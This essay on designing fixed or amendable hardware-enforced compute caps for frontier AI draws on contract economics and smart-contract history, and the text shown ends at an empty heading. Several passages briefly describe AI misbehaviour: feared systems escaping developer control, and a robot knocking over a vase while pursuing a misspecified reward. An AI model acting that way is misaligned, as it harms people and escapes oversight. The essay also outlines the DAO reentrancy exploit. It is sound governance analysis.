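# Fixed or Amendable: Designing Automatically Enforced Limits on Frontier AI

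## Red lines for AI and how a machine could enforce them

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit on AI development or use that is meant never to be crossed. One common proposal would forbid letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid training a system so capable that its developers could no longer control it. Societies usually enforce limits through people, with inspectors who look for violations of the law and courts that punish them. But training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so some researchers have proposed making the chips themselves block the forbidden act.

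Suppose that a group of states bans every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Every AI chip in those states carries a counter, and the chips stop when the combined count for a run reaches the limit. A public laboratory starts training a model that predicts how proteins bind to one another, for use in vaccine design. It has 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, and on the fifty-eighth day they stop. The states were worried about general-purpose systems that could write malicious software or escape their developers' control. The laboratory's model can do neither, but the limit still applies to it because the counters track only the number of operations.

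The laboratory is invented, but the device is a real proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof FLOP caps that automatically halt a computation after a set number of operations.

A figure like 10²⁶ is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Existing laws contain such thresholds too, but crossing one gives a developer extra duties and doesn't block the computation. Automatic enforcement means that a device blocks the forbidden act without a human decision at the time. A rule is amendable if an agreed procedure can change it after it takes effect, and fixed if not. Automatic enforcement and amendability are separate choices. Chips could automatically enforce a limit that states revise every year, and a treaty could set a limit that nobody may revise but rely on inspectors to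 enforce it. The laboratory is stuck because its chips automatically enforce a limit that nobody has the power to change.

### A processor that checks the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest designs for such a device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They wrote the paper for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Their device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a second processor, a tamper-proof enclosure and, optionally, a set of rules to an ordinary AI chip.

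The second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state. One guarantee processor could not enforce the 10²⁶ limit alone, because each of the laboratory's 20,000 chips performs only a small share of the run. The guarantee processors therefore exchange authenticated messages, so each can confirm that a figure came from another genuine device. By combining their figures, they can show that a model took less than a certain total FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues emphasize this privacy because rival states would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their training code.

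A guarantee processor is of little use if the chip's owner can cut it out of the circuit, so an enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret information inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. Without that key, the device can no longer prove anything to anyone. The designers also describe a harsher response, in which the device permanently ruins the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. They keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

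The ruleset is a machine-readable file of rules that the guarantee processor applies to the chip's work. Its rules could prohibit any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, require an unexpired licence for runs above some size, or require large models to include particular safety features. The ruleset is optional, and without one a FlexHEG device only produces verifiable statements about what the chip has done. A device with a ruleset accepts a new version only with valid cryptographic signatures from whoever has the authority to change it. In Petrie and colleagues' design, that could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that the guarantee processor should block the chip unless firmware updates are installed regularly, for example every three months, so that security fixes and rule changes reach every device.

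Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand tampering by a state. Ansari considers that the wrong standard and would settle for tamper evidence, meaning that a break-in leaves traces inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals and cameras in nuclear plants in a similar way. Tamper evidence is probably enough if the aim is to catch cheating and respond to it. It is less useful for a limit meant to make the act impossible, because a government that has broken open its chips may finish the forbidden run before an inspector arrives.

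### Rules that already execute themselves

Nobody has yet governed AI training with self-executing rules, so evidence about how such rules behave has to come from another field. The nearest working precedent is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its coded conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no single operator. A simple smart contract might hold a buyer's payment, release it to the seller if the buyer confirms delivery by 1 June, and otherwise return it. Every computer in the network runs the same code and records the same result, and no clerk or judge approves the transfer. If the code contains a mistake, the network executes that too. People have trusted large sums to such programs since the Ethereum blockchain opened in 2015. Some developers made their code unchangeable and others kept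 the power to upgrade it, and thieves have attacked both kinds. A smart contract has complete control over its assets because they are entries in the ledger itself, whereas a guarantee processor has to measure physical work on a machine that an adversary may own. Still, the designers of a chip limit also have to decide whether anyone should be able to change the code once it is running.

### Unforeseen cases, emergencies and disputes

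Three problems make that question hard, and the laboratory can run into all of them.

The vaccine model is an unforeseen case. The limit uses total FLOP as a stand-in for danger, which fails for a large model with narrow abilities. It can also miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. Ansari counts improvements in algorithms among the main threats to any control based on computation. A developer with a more efficient method might build the feared system with 10²⁵ FLOP, and no chip would block the run. A fixed limit can therefore become too strict for some models and, at the same time, too lax for others.

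Now suppose that a new virus is spreading while the chips stand idle. The states can grant exceptions, but the procedure takes six months. In an emergency like this, the change comes too late even if everyone agrees about what the rule says and what should happen. An emergency can also call for a stricter limit. If researchers discovered that much smaller runs were producing uncontrollable systems, waiting six months to lower the limit would be just as harmful.

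Or suppose the laboratory had trained a general protein model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then used it as the starting point for a second run of the same size. The laboratory says these were two permitted runs, but a rival state counts them as one forbidden run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The text of the limit may not settle which is right. Under an ordinary law, a court would hear both sides before deciding, but automatic enforcement relies on code in which an engineer has already defined when one run ends and another begins. The chips act on that definition before anyone has heard the arguments.

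Giving somebody the power to grant an exception, suspend the limit or rule on its meaning would remedy each problem, but whoever can use that power to allow a vaccine model can also use it to allow the system that the limit was supposed to prevent. A guarantee processor can check that a signature is authentic, but not that the signatories had a good reason or that nobody bribed or threatened them. Critics of chip controls make the related complaint that any outside power over a chip is a backdoor.

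If no one has the power to change the device, the laboratory has no recourse, and the limit itself is still not safe. Someone will eventually find a firmware flaw that lets a run go uncounted, and on a device that accepts no updates the flaw is permanent. Yet even the modest three-monthly update in the FlexHEG design gives its issuers a great deal of power. They could stop every chip by withholding an update, or disguise a looser ruleset as a security fix. Some power to change the device seems unavoidable, but a designer can control who holds it, how far it reaches, and whether everyone else can see it in use.

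### What chips can do at the end of 2026

Chips on the market can already report some information about themselves. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data that the servers send and communication delays. Delays limit how far away a chip can be because signals travel at a limited speed, roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal travels from a trusted server to a chip and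 back within one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away.

This timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters a good deal when the chip is rented out. NVIDIA's announcement does not mention any way to stop a chip from running, so the method might reveal a smuggled chip but would not disable it.

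Chips that count a training run's FLOP and stop the run are much further off. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put on-chip metering among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Chips seem to have enough room for it. One design Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each needing a licence to keep working, and would use less than 1% of the transistors on NVIDIA's H100. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but engineers built them for debugging. Because firmware can reach them, Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. The FlexHEG design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that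 some version is feasible, though they concede that early ones may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread enough. At that pace, a programme that began today would deliver an enforceable limit between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. More money might shorten the development, but the spread of the new chips is harder to speed up because it depends on how quickly data centres replace their old ones. Until then, regulators who use compute thresholds must rely on developers' reports about their own training runs, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking those reports.

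### Chip-security bills in the United States

The US Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the measures needed to be included. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling it "a significant endorsement". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to pass, but it had not done so as of 4 December.

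The act would demand little of the chips themselves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which it defines to include periodic on-site audits. The department could therefore satisfy the act by sending people to count chips. The quoted wording does not rule out audits on a predictable schedule, and Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that such audits would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

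Industry has disputed whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation, but its decision at the end of November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence abroad fits Foster's account better than the association's. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check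 before connecting. This would fully automate enforcement of a rule about who may run a chip, but would not limit what the chip computes.

### International calls for red lines

None of these bills contains a red line for AI development, and governments have not agreed on one internationally. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and enforce them robustly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The letter gave examples of possible red lines but left the choice to governments.

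Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but it set no common limits. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports a Canadian list of six governments and ten companies. It also reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are on neither list.

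The signatories promise a shared framework for evaluating frontier (the most capable) models and early warning of serious incidents. The text contains no compute threshold, list of forbidden capabilities or deadline. The closest it comes to enforcement is a commitment by developers to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Each developer would build its own mechanism and decide when to use it, since the text sets no common limit that would trigger a shutdown. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped to organise the Global Call, says the declaration lacks enforcement power.

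## What to fix in advance and what to leave open

If governments agree on a red line, they will have to write it without knowing which cases will come up. The 10²⁶ FLOP limit in the laboratory's story had no rule for narrow scientific models or for training runs that start from an earlier model. Economists would call it an incomplete contract, an agreement that has no rule for some possible circumstances. Since the 1980s, they have learned a lot about which terms to settle at signing, which to leave open, and who should decide the open ones. Their examples mostly involve firms that buy from each other, so applying the results to rival states requires some care.

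### Why agreements have gaps

Nobody can think of everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) imagine a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop. Neither side meant the farmer to deliver in that case, but neither thought to include an exception.

Parties also leave out events that they do foresee, because every extra clause takes time to work out and write. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) derives two kinds of gap from this effort. A contract has rigidity if its obligations vary too little with circumstances, and discretion if it describes the required behaviour in too little detail. The 10²⁶ limit is rigid because the same number applies to a chatbot and a protein model. A duty to train large models "with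 reasonable care" would leave discretion. People can accept such a clause and argue later about what it requires, but an engineer putting it on a chip has to decide that in advance, as with the laboratory's second run.

The cost of drafting a contract can matter even when the stakes are huge. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, describes a model by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry in which tiny drafting costs are enough to make an imprecise contract optimal. If a contract grades performance on ten levels, adding an eleventh requires wording that separates it from all the others. The drafting work thus grows with the square of the number of levels, while the new level improves decisions in only a narrow range of cases. The cost of proving a breach does not have this effect, because the parties pay it only for acts that occur. AI systems that draft clauses almost for free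 should therefore make contracts more complete, though Rinehart notes that somebody would still have to produce evidence of a breach.

Evidence is the harder problem for a chip limit. Economists call a fact unverifiable if the parties know it but no court could establish it, and a guarantee processor can establish far less than a court. It cannot confirm, for instance, that a run is for vaccine design. States could easily write "vaccine research is exempt" into a treaty, but the chips could not apply the exemption until someone whose signature they accept certified that a particular run qualifies.

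Instead of writing a longer text at the start, parties can write a short one and add to it later. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) studies parties in repeated dealings who pay for each detail they write. Depending on the circumstances, their cheapest plan is either to write the contingencies in from the start or to write a simple default and amend it when an exception comes up. Parties who amend as they go must also decide who may make the changes.

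### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, gave what became the standard answer. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define the owner of an asset as whoever holds the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a set number of copies and then wants another print run that the contract doesn't cover, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

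Ownership matters even if the two sides always reach a sensible deal, because it changes what they do beforehand. Say the publisher could spend $6,000 on publicity that would make a second print run worth an extra $10,000. A printer who owns the press can refuse to print until the publisher hands over half of the gain. The publisher would then get only $5,000 after spending $6,000, so it skips the publicity, even though the two sides together would have profited from it. Economists call this hold-up. A publisher that owned the press would keep the whole $10,000 and pay for the publicity, but the printer would then have less reason to run the press well. Grossman and Hart conclude that residual rights should go to the side whose control adds more to the joint result, and that taking them away from the other side always has a drawback.

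They assume that nobody can write the later decision or the earlier investments into the contract. They also assume that both sides will later know the same facts and can bargain at no cost. Bargaining therefore always leads to an efficient decision, and only the earlier investments suffer. These assumptions fit rival states badly. Such states hide facts from each other and can negotiate for years, so a dispute over an AI limit could ruin the later decision as well.

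The company that buys a FlexHEG chip owns it in the everyday sense, but whoever can sign a new ruleset holds the residual control right, the right to decide whatever the agreement leaves open. If the vaccine exemption needs every state's signature, any one state can block the laboratory, for example by refusing to sign until it gets a trade concession. A laboratory that expects this may never start the project.

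Fixing an amendment procedure in advance gives only partial protection. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found severe limits on what a built-in revision procedure can achieve, because the parties can always agree to replace the contract. Treaties have the same weakness, since states that jointly adopted a ban on amendments can jointly abolish it. But a chip with no update mechanism will keep enforcing the old limit, whatever the states agree, until somebody replaces the chip. A fixed chip limit is therefore a stronger commitment than an ordinary contract, but even unanimous agreement cannot quickly correct a mistake in it.

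### Tight and loose contracts

*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) examines how much a contract should leave open. It treats a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties promise not to consider anything off the list and bargain freely over whatever is on it. A red line has the same form, since it excludes some uses of AI and leaves the rest open.

In their example, a buyer needs an input worth 20, and the seller's cost will be either 10 or 16 with equal probability. The buyer must first invest to be able to use the input. A tight contract fixes the price at 10. The seller then delivers only if the cost is 10, so the buyer gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. A loose contract allows any price from 10 to 16. The seller now always delivers, but when the cost is 10 the seller bargains the price up to 15. The buyer gains 5 in that case and 4 when the cost is 16,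 or 4.5 on average.

The loose contract creates more total value than the tight one, 7 against 5, but the buyer does better under the tight one. If the investment costs 4.8, for example, the buyer won't invest under a loose contract. The best available arrangement is then a contract that is tight for 60% of the trading period and loose for the rest. Both parties accept that some worthwhile trades will fail. The result depends on their ability to commit not to renegotiate.

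Hart and Moore also conclude that parties should leave a term open only to the extent that they are truly uncertain what will be best. Fixing the price is more important than fixing the quality, because the parties' interests in the price are directly opposed, whereas both gain something from an efficient choice of quality. In an AI agreement, the closest thing to a price is probably each state's share of the permitted computation. If the shares were open at every review, states would fight over them each time. The method of counting operations is more like quality, since all the states that intend to comply want counters that work. That is a reason to fix the shares firmly and leave the counting method open to revision.

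### Contracts about gains and losses

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the foundations of this theory. Hold-up models usually assume that the parties cannot describe future events but can still estimate what they stand to gain or lose, since they need that estimate to decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole proved that, in most such models, these parties are no worse off for being unable to describe the events, because they can write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details once they know them.

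The parties might lie about their gains. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains a scheme that would keep them honest. Suppose a buyer claims that a product is worth 12 when it is really worth 20. The seller may challenge the claim, in which case the buyer pays a fine and must choose between two offers, such as no trade or the product at a price of 15. A buyer who valued the product at 12 would refuse to trade, but this buyer prefers to pay 15, which reveals the lie. If the buyer chooses no trade, the challenge has failed and the seller pays double the fine. Sellers therefore challenge only false claims, and buyers have no reason to lie.

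Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied that the parties would renegotiate. If the seller's double fine went to the buyer, the buyer would have a reason to make valid challenges fail, so the fine must go to an outsider. But the buyer and seller would both rather split the money than give it away, and once they expect to do so, the fine loses its deterrent effect. In sufficiently complex settings, such schemes achieve no more than having no contract. Maskin answered with a random fine. After a failed challenge, a coin flip decides whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum from the buyer. The buyer gains nothing on average, but a seller who dislikes risk will still want to avoid the coin flip.

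For AI, the dispute over renegotiation matters less than Maskin's concession that people may not be able to forecast their gains and losses so well. States would have to put probabilities on the harm from systems that nobody has built, and no fine is large enough to make up for a catastrophe. Good forecasts may still not be enough for a chip, which can only apply a description. *Unforeseen Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002) models two parties who can calculate their expected payoffs but cannot describe the relevant events in an agreement, even approximately. Even if Maskin and Tirole are entirely right, their theorem is a better argument for an amendable limit than for a fixed one, because their solution requires somebody to fill in the details later, which a permanently fixed ruleset rules out.

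### Resentment as a cost of flexibility

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, identify a drawback of flexible contracts that is unrelated to investment. In their model, a court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. Each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and "shades", holding back cooperation. Each dollar of grievance leads to shading that costs the other side θ dollars, where θ is at most 1.

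Suppose a product is worth 20 to the buyer and costs 10 to make, and the contract permits any price from 10 to 20. At a price of 14, the buyer pays 4 more than the lowest permitted price and the seller receives 6 less than the highest. These two grievances add up to 10 at any price in the range. If θ is 0.5, shading destroys 5 of the 10 that the trade creates. A contract that permitted only prices from 10 to 12 would reduce the loss to 1, but the seller would refuse to deliver if the cost rose above 12.

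Hart and Moore acknowledged that these psychological assumptions were strong and that no existing experiment supported them precisely. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, then tested them in a laboratory with 328 participants. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract with a range of prices, and sellers competed for the contracts in an auction. Costs were low 80% of the time, and when they were high only the flexible contract allowed a trade. Sellers could deliver low quality, which cost them 5 and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it. When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of rigid contracts but only 75% of flexible ones, even though they received higher prices under the flexible ones. Buyers earned 77.9 on average from a rigid contract and 68.9 from a flexible one.

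This result supports rigid contracts less than it appears to. Combined earnings were almost identical under the two types of contract, at about 96, but sellers earned 27.2 from flexible contracts and 18.1 from rigid ones, so rigidity mostly moved money to the buyers. The experimenters had also made low costs common, which favours a fixed price. When they removed the competition between sellers, significant shading appeared in rigid contracts as well. Apparently the sellers had accepted a low fixed price because fair competition had set it.

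States do not join treaties through auctions. A government that thinks stronger powers dictated a limit might resent it, however rigid it is, and could shade by delaying inspections or keeping old, unmonitored chips in service. Detailed exemptions may also cause trouble. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) argue that parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose, even for events they could easily describe, because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. If a treaty exempted vaccine models by name, developers of cancer drugs might feel entitled to the same treatment and fight harder for it than if the treaty had named no exemptions.

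### Commitment when the decision-maker is tempted

The danger discussed so far comes from the other party. Economists who study monetary policy and saving have examined another danger, that a decision-maker will make a sensible rule and later want to break it. This could easily happen to a government that signs a red line, for instance when its own leading company is about to reach the limit. But the government may have a good reason for wanting an exception, so a rule that gives its wishes no weight will sometimes be wrong.

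*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can override the banker, but only by incurring a penalty that it sets in advance. Lohmann shows that the best penalty is above zero but finite. In normal times the banker ignores the government, because an override would not be worth the penalty. After a severe economic shock, the banker gives way just enough to avoid an override. In the model, the government therefore never uses its override power, but having it changes policy in a crisis. The result requires that both sides observe the shock and that the government cannot secretly lower the penalty afterwards. A chip limit could imitate this with an amendment procedure that is public and politically difficult but possible.

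*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies which rule works best when only the person bound by it can see whether an exception is needed. In the model, a person divides money between spending and saving. Some months bring real extra needs, but the person is tempted to overspend every month. The best rule is a cap on spending, with complete freedom below it and no exceptions above it, because people without extra needs would also claim any exception. The proof requires that the probability of large needs not fall off too steeply, and this condition becomes stricter as the temptation grows. A plain compute cap fits this case well, because a state that cannot check another's reasons for wanting a bigger run has little to gain from listening to them.

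A state can sometimes check the facts, but doing so takes resources. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies an agent who is better informed than the rule-maker but always wants to go further than the rule-maker would like. If verification takes few enough resources, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent acts freely below the threshold but must ask for verification to go above it, and the rule-maker then permits whatever the facts justify. Under such a rule, the vaccine laboratory could train up to 10²⁶ FLOP without asking anyone, but would have to open its project to reviewers to go further. If verification takes many resources, the best rule may require it only for a middle range of actions.

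Halac and Yared assume that verification reveals the truth. If a developer can deceive or bribe the reviewers, it can easily use the escape clause to get around the limit, and a cap without an escape clause may be better.

### Weighing repairs against wrongful loosening

A rough calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose a cap turns out to be wrong with probability p, and keeping a wrong cap causes a loss of R. If the cap is amendable, the people who control it correct a wrong cap with probability f. They also loosen a right cap with probability q, through pressure, bribery or honest error, causing a loss of D.

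A fixed cap has an expected cost of p·R. An amendable cap has an expected cost of p·(1−f)·R from wrong caps that nobody repairs, plus (1−p)·q·D from right caps that somebody loosens. Amending is therefore better when

p·f·R > (1−p)·q·D

The following table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.3, f = 0.8 and D = 100 throughout.

| Case | Gain from repairs, p·f·R | Loss from wrongful loosening, (1−p)·q·D | Better rule |
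|---|---|---|---|
| Cap too strict: R = 10, q = 0.1 | 2.4 | 7 | Fixed |
| Same cap, better procedure: R = 10, q = 0.02 | 2.4 | 1.4 | Amendable |
| Cap dangerously loose: R = 100, q = 0.1 | 24 | 7 | Amendable |

In the first case, keeping a wrong cap delays useful research, while loosening a right one could let somebody build the system that the states feared. The fixed rule is better here, even though the amenders are right far more often than not. Amending would be worthwhile only if they reduced q below about 0.034, or one wrongful loosening in every 29 opportunities. In the second case, amending is worthwhile.

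In the third case, which defenders of fixed limits tend to overlook, better algorithms have made a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP far too generous, and keeping it is as dangerous as wrongly loosening a good one. When R and D are equal, they cancel out, and amending is the better rule whenever p·f is greater than (1−p)·q. The size of the catastrophe then does not favour either rule. Anyone who wants a permanent limit because the stakes are enormous also has to show that the limit is unlikely to become too loose.

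A designer can do little about p, but the amendment procedure largely determines q. Suppose five approvers decide independently, and each would sign a proper repair with probability 0.9 and a wrongful loosening with probability 0.2. With R = 10, one approver acting alone gives a gain of 2.7 and a loss of 14, so a fixed cap would be better. If any four of the five must sign, q falls to about 0.007 and f rises slightly to 0.92, which gives a gain of about 2.8 and a loss of about 0.5. Requiring all five signatures makes q almost zero, but f drops to 0.59 because a single refusal blocks a repair, so the net benefit is smaller than with four.

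The improvement depends on the approvers being independent. If one powerful state can pressure all five at once, q goes back to 0.2 however many signatures the rule requires. A designer can also reasonably require fewer signatures to tighten a cap than to loosen it, because wrongly tightening it blocks some research but doesn't release a dangerous system.

The probabilities also need a time period. A 2% annual chance of wrongful loosening becomes an 18% chance over ten years, and the chance that the cap has become outdated also grows over that time. Nobody has measured f or q for an AI limit, so the calculation cannot settle the matter, but people who disagree can use it to identify which number they disagree about.

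### Institutions that fill the gaps

Most contracts work tolerably well without this arithmetic because courts and customs fill in what the contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this as the main lesson for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They compare a contract to a reward function, the scoring rule that a system learns to maximise. Designers cannot write a complete reward function, for reasons similar to those that prevent lawyers from writing a complete contract.

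Their main example, borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom have added an implied term to the contract. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

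The implied term against breaking the vase has exceptions. If the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, most people would want the worker to hurry without worrying about the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that AI systems will instead need to be able to predict what the surrounding community would condemn.

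Economists warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A cap on total FLOP creates a similar incentive, because it rewards developers for getting more capability from each operation.

A guarantee processor that counts operations has the same problem as the robot, because it cannot infer that the states never meant to stop vaccine research. But the comparison also suggests a remedy. People can decide what the limit implies in a new case and send the chip a signed change to the ruleset, so the chip does not have to understand the norm itself.

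Drafters who deliberately leave a gap in an AI limit also have to create an institution to fill it, one whose answers the parties will accept. Even national courts often lack the information to judge what the parties to a contract have done, as Scott observes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, and legal enforcement is only one of the ways people hold each other to a bargain. States have much less to fall back on. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between them only if they consent, and they share few customs about what counts as an acceptable training run. The drafters therefore cannot rely on implied terms as the parties to a private contract can.

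## What happened when smart contracts could not be changed

Some smart contract developers did not want any institution to fill gaps in their rules, so they made their code immutable, meaning that nobody, not even they, could change it after release.

### The case for immutable code

Anyone who puts money into a changeable contract has to trust the people who can change it as well as the rules. Those people may turn dishonest, or a thief may steal the cryptographic keys they use to approve changes. A government could order them to seize a customer's funds. If no keys exist, none of these attacks is possible. Immutable code also prevents hold-up, because nobody can demand a concession for leaving the rules alone.

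The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where a payment in ether (Ethereum's currency) came from, initially controlled users' funds through a wallet with shared keys. They gave up that control in May 2020. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) quotes co-founder Roman Storm calling the result "completely trustless and unstoppable". Blockchain developers use "trustless" as praise for a system whose users don't have to trust anyone.

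Attackers can exploit the mechanism for upgrading a contract. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 cases in which an attacker used an upgrade to insert malicious code, with losses of about $115 million. Most of these cases began with stolen keys. A chip limit without an update mechanism would be safe from this kind of attack, so a state could give up its largest training runs without fearing that a rival would later bribe or hack the people who approve updates.

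### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, worth about $150 million and equal to 14% of all ether in existence.

An investor could leave only by moving their share into a "child DAO", a separate fund running the same code. The function that did this sent the ether before it updated the investor's balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this order with a program that requested another payment each time it received one. The recorded balance had not changed yet, so the contract kept paying. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $60 million, into a child DAO.

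Fortune's *Blockchain VC Fund Hacked* (2016) quotes an open letter from someone who said they were the attacker and had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. The writer thus treated the code as the whole agreement, whatever its programmers had intended.

The attacker could not spend the ether yet, because the developers had built a 27-day wait into every new child DAO to make leaving the fund difficult. On the day of the theft, Ethereum's creator, Buterin, pointed out in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that this left time to respond. Turning a child DAO's holdings back into ether took another 34 days, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). But the wait also trapped honest investors. A child DAO had the same flaw as its parent, and replacing its code took at least seven days, so the attacker could have followed fleeing investors and robbed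 them there. A compulsory wait can delay a repair as well as a theft, as happened at the lending service Compound in 2021.

Nobody could recover the ether from inside The DAO, so the rescue had to come from the people who ran Ethereum. Buterin first proposed new software that would reject any transaction reducing the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs, which would have frozen the ether without returning it. Developers dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They instead prepared a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that is incompatible with older software. The fork would move the diverted ether to a recovery address, where investors could exchange their tokens for it.

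Ethereum Foundation's *To Fork or Not to Fork* (2016) announced that a vote would determine whether Geth, the main Ethereum software, would adopt the fork by default. The voting tool weighted each vote by how much ether the voter held. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and investors who adopted it could avoid losing any of the ether they had put in, as LexBlog reports. Some people rejected the fork because they thought a ledger was no longer worth having if its community could edit it. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

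Although the DAO's code was immutable, the platform it ran on could be changed. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", the people who collectively decide what the network's rules should be. They had always been able to change the rules, but no written procedure governed when they could do so. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised developers to keep no more than about $10 million in a contract, except in some that the community could easily rescue with a fork.

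### The Parity freeze

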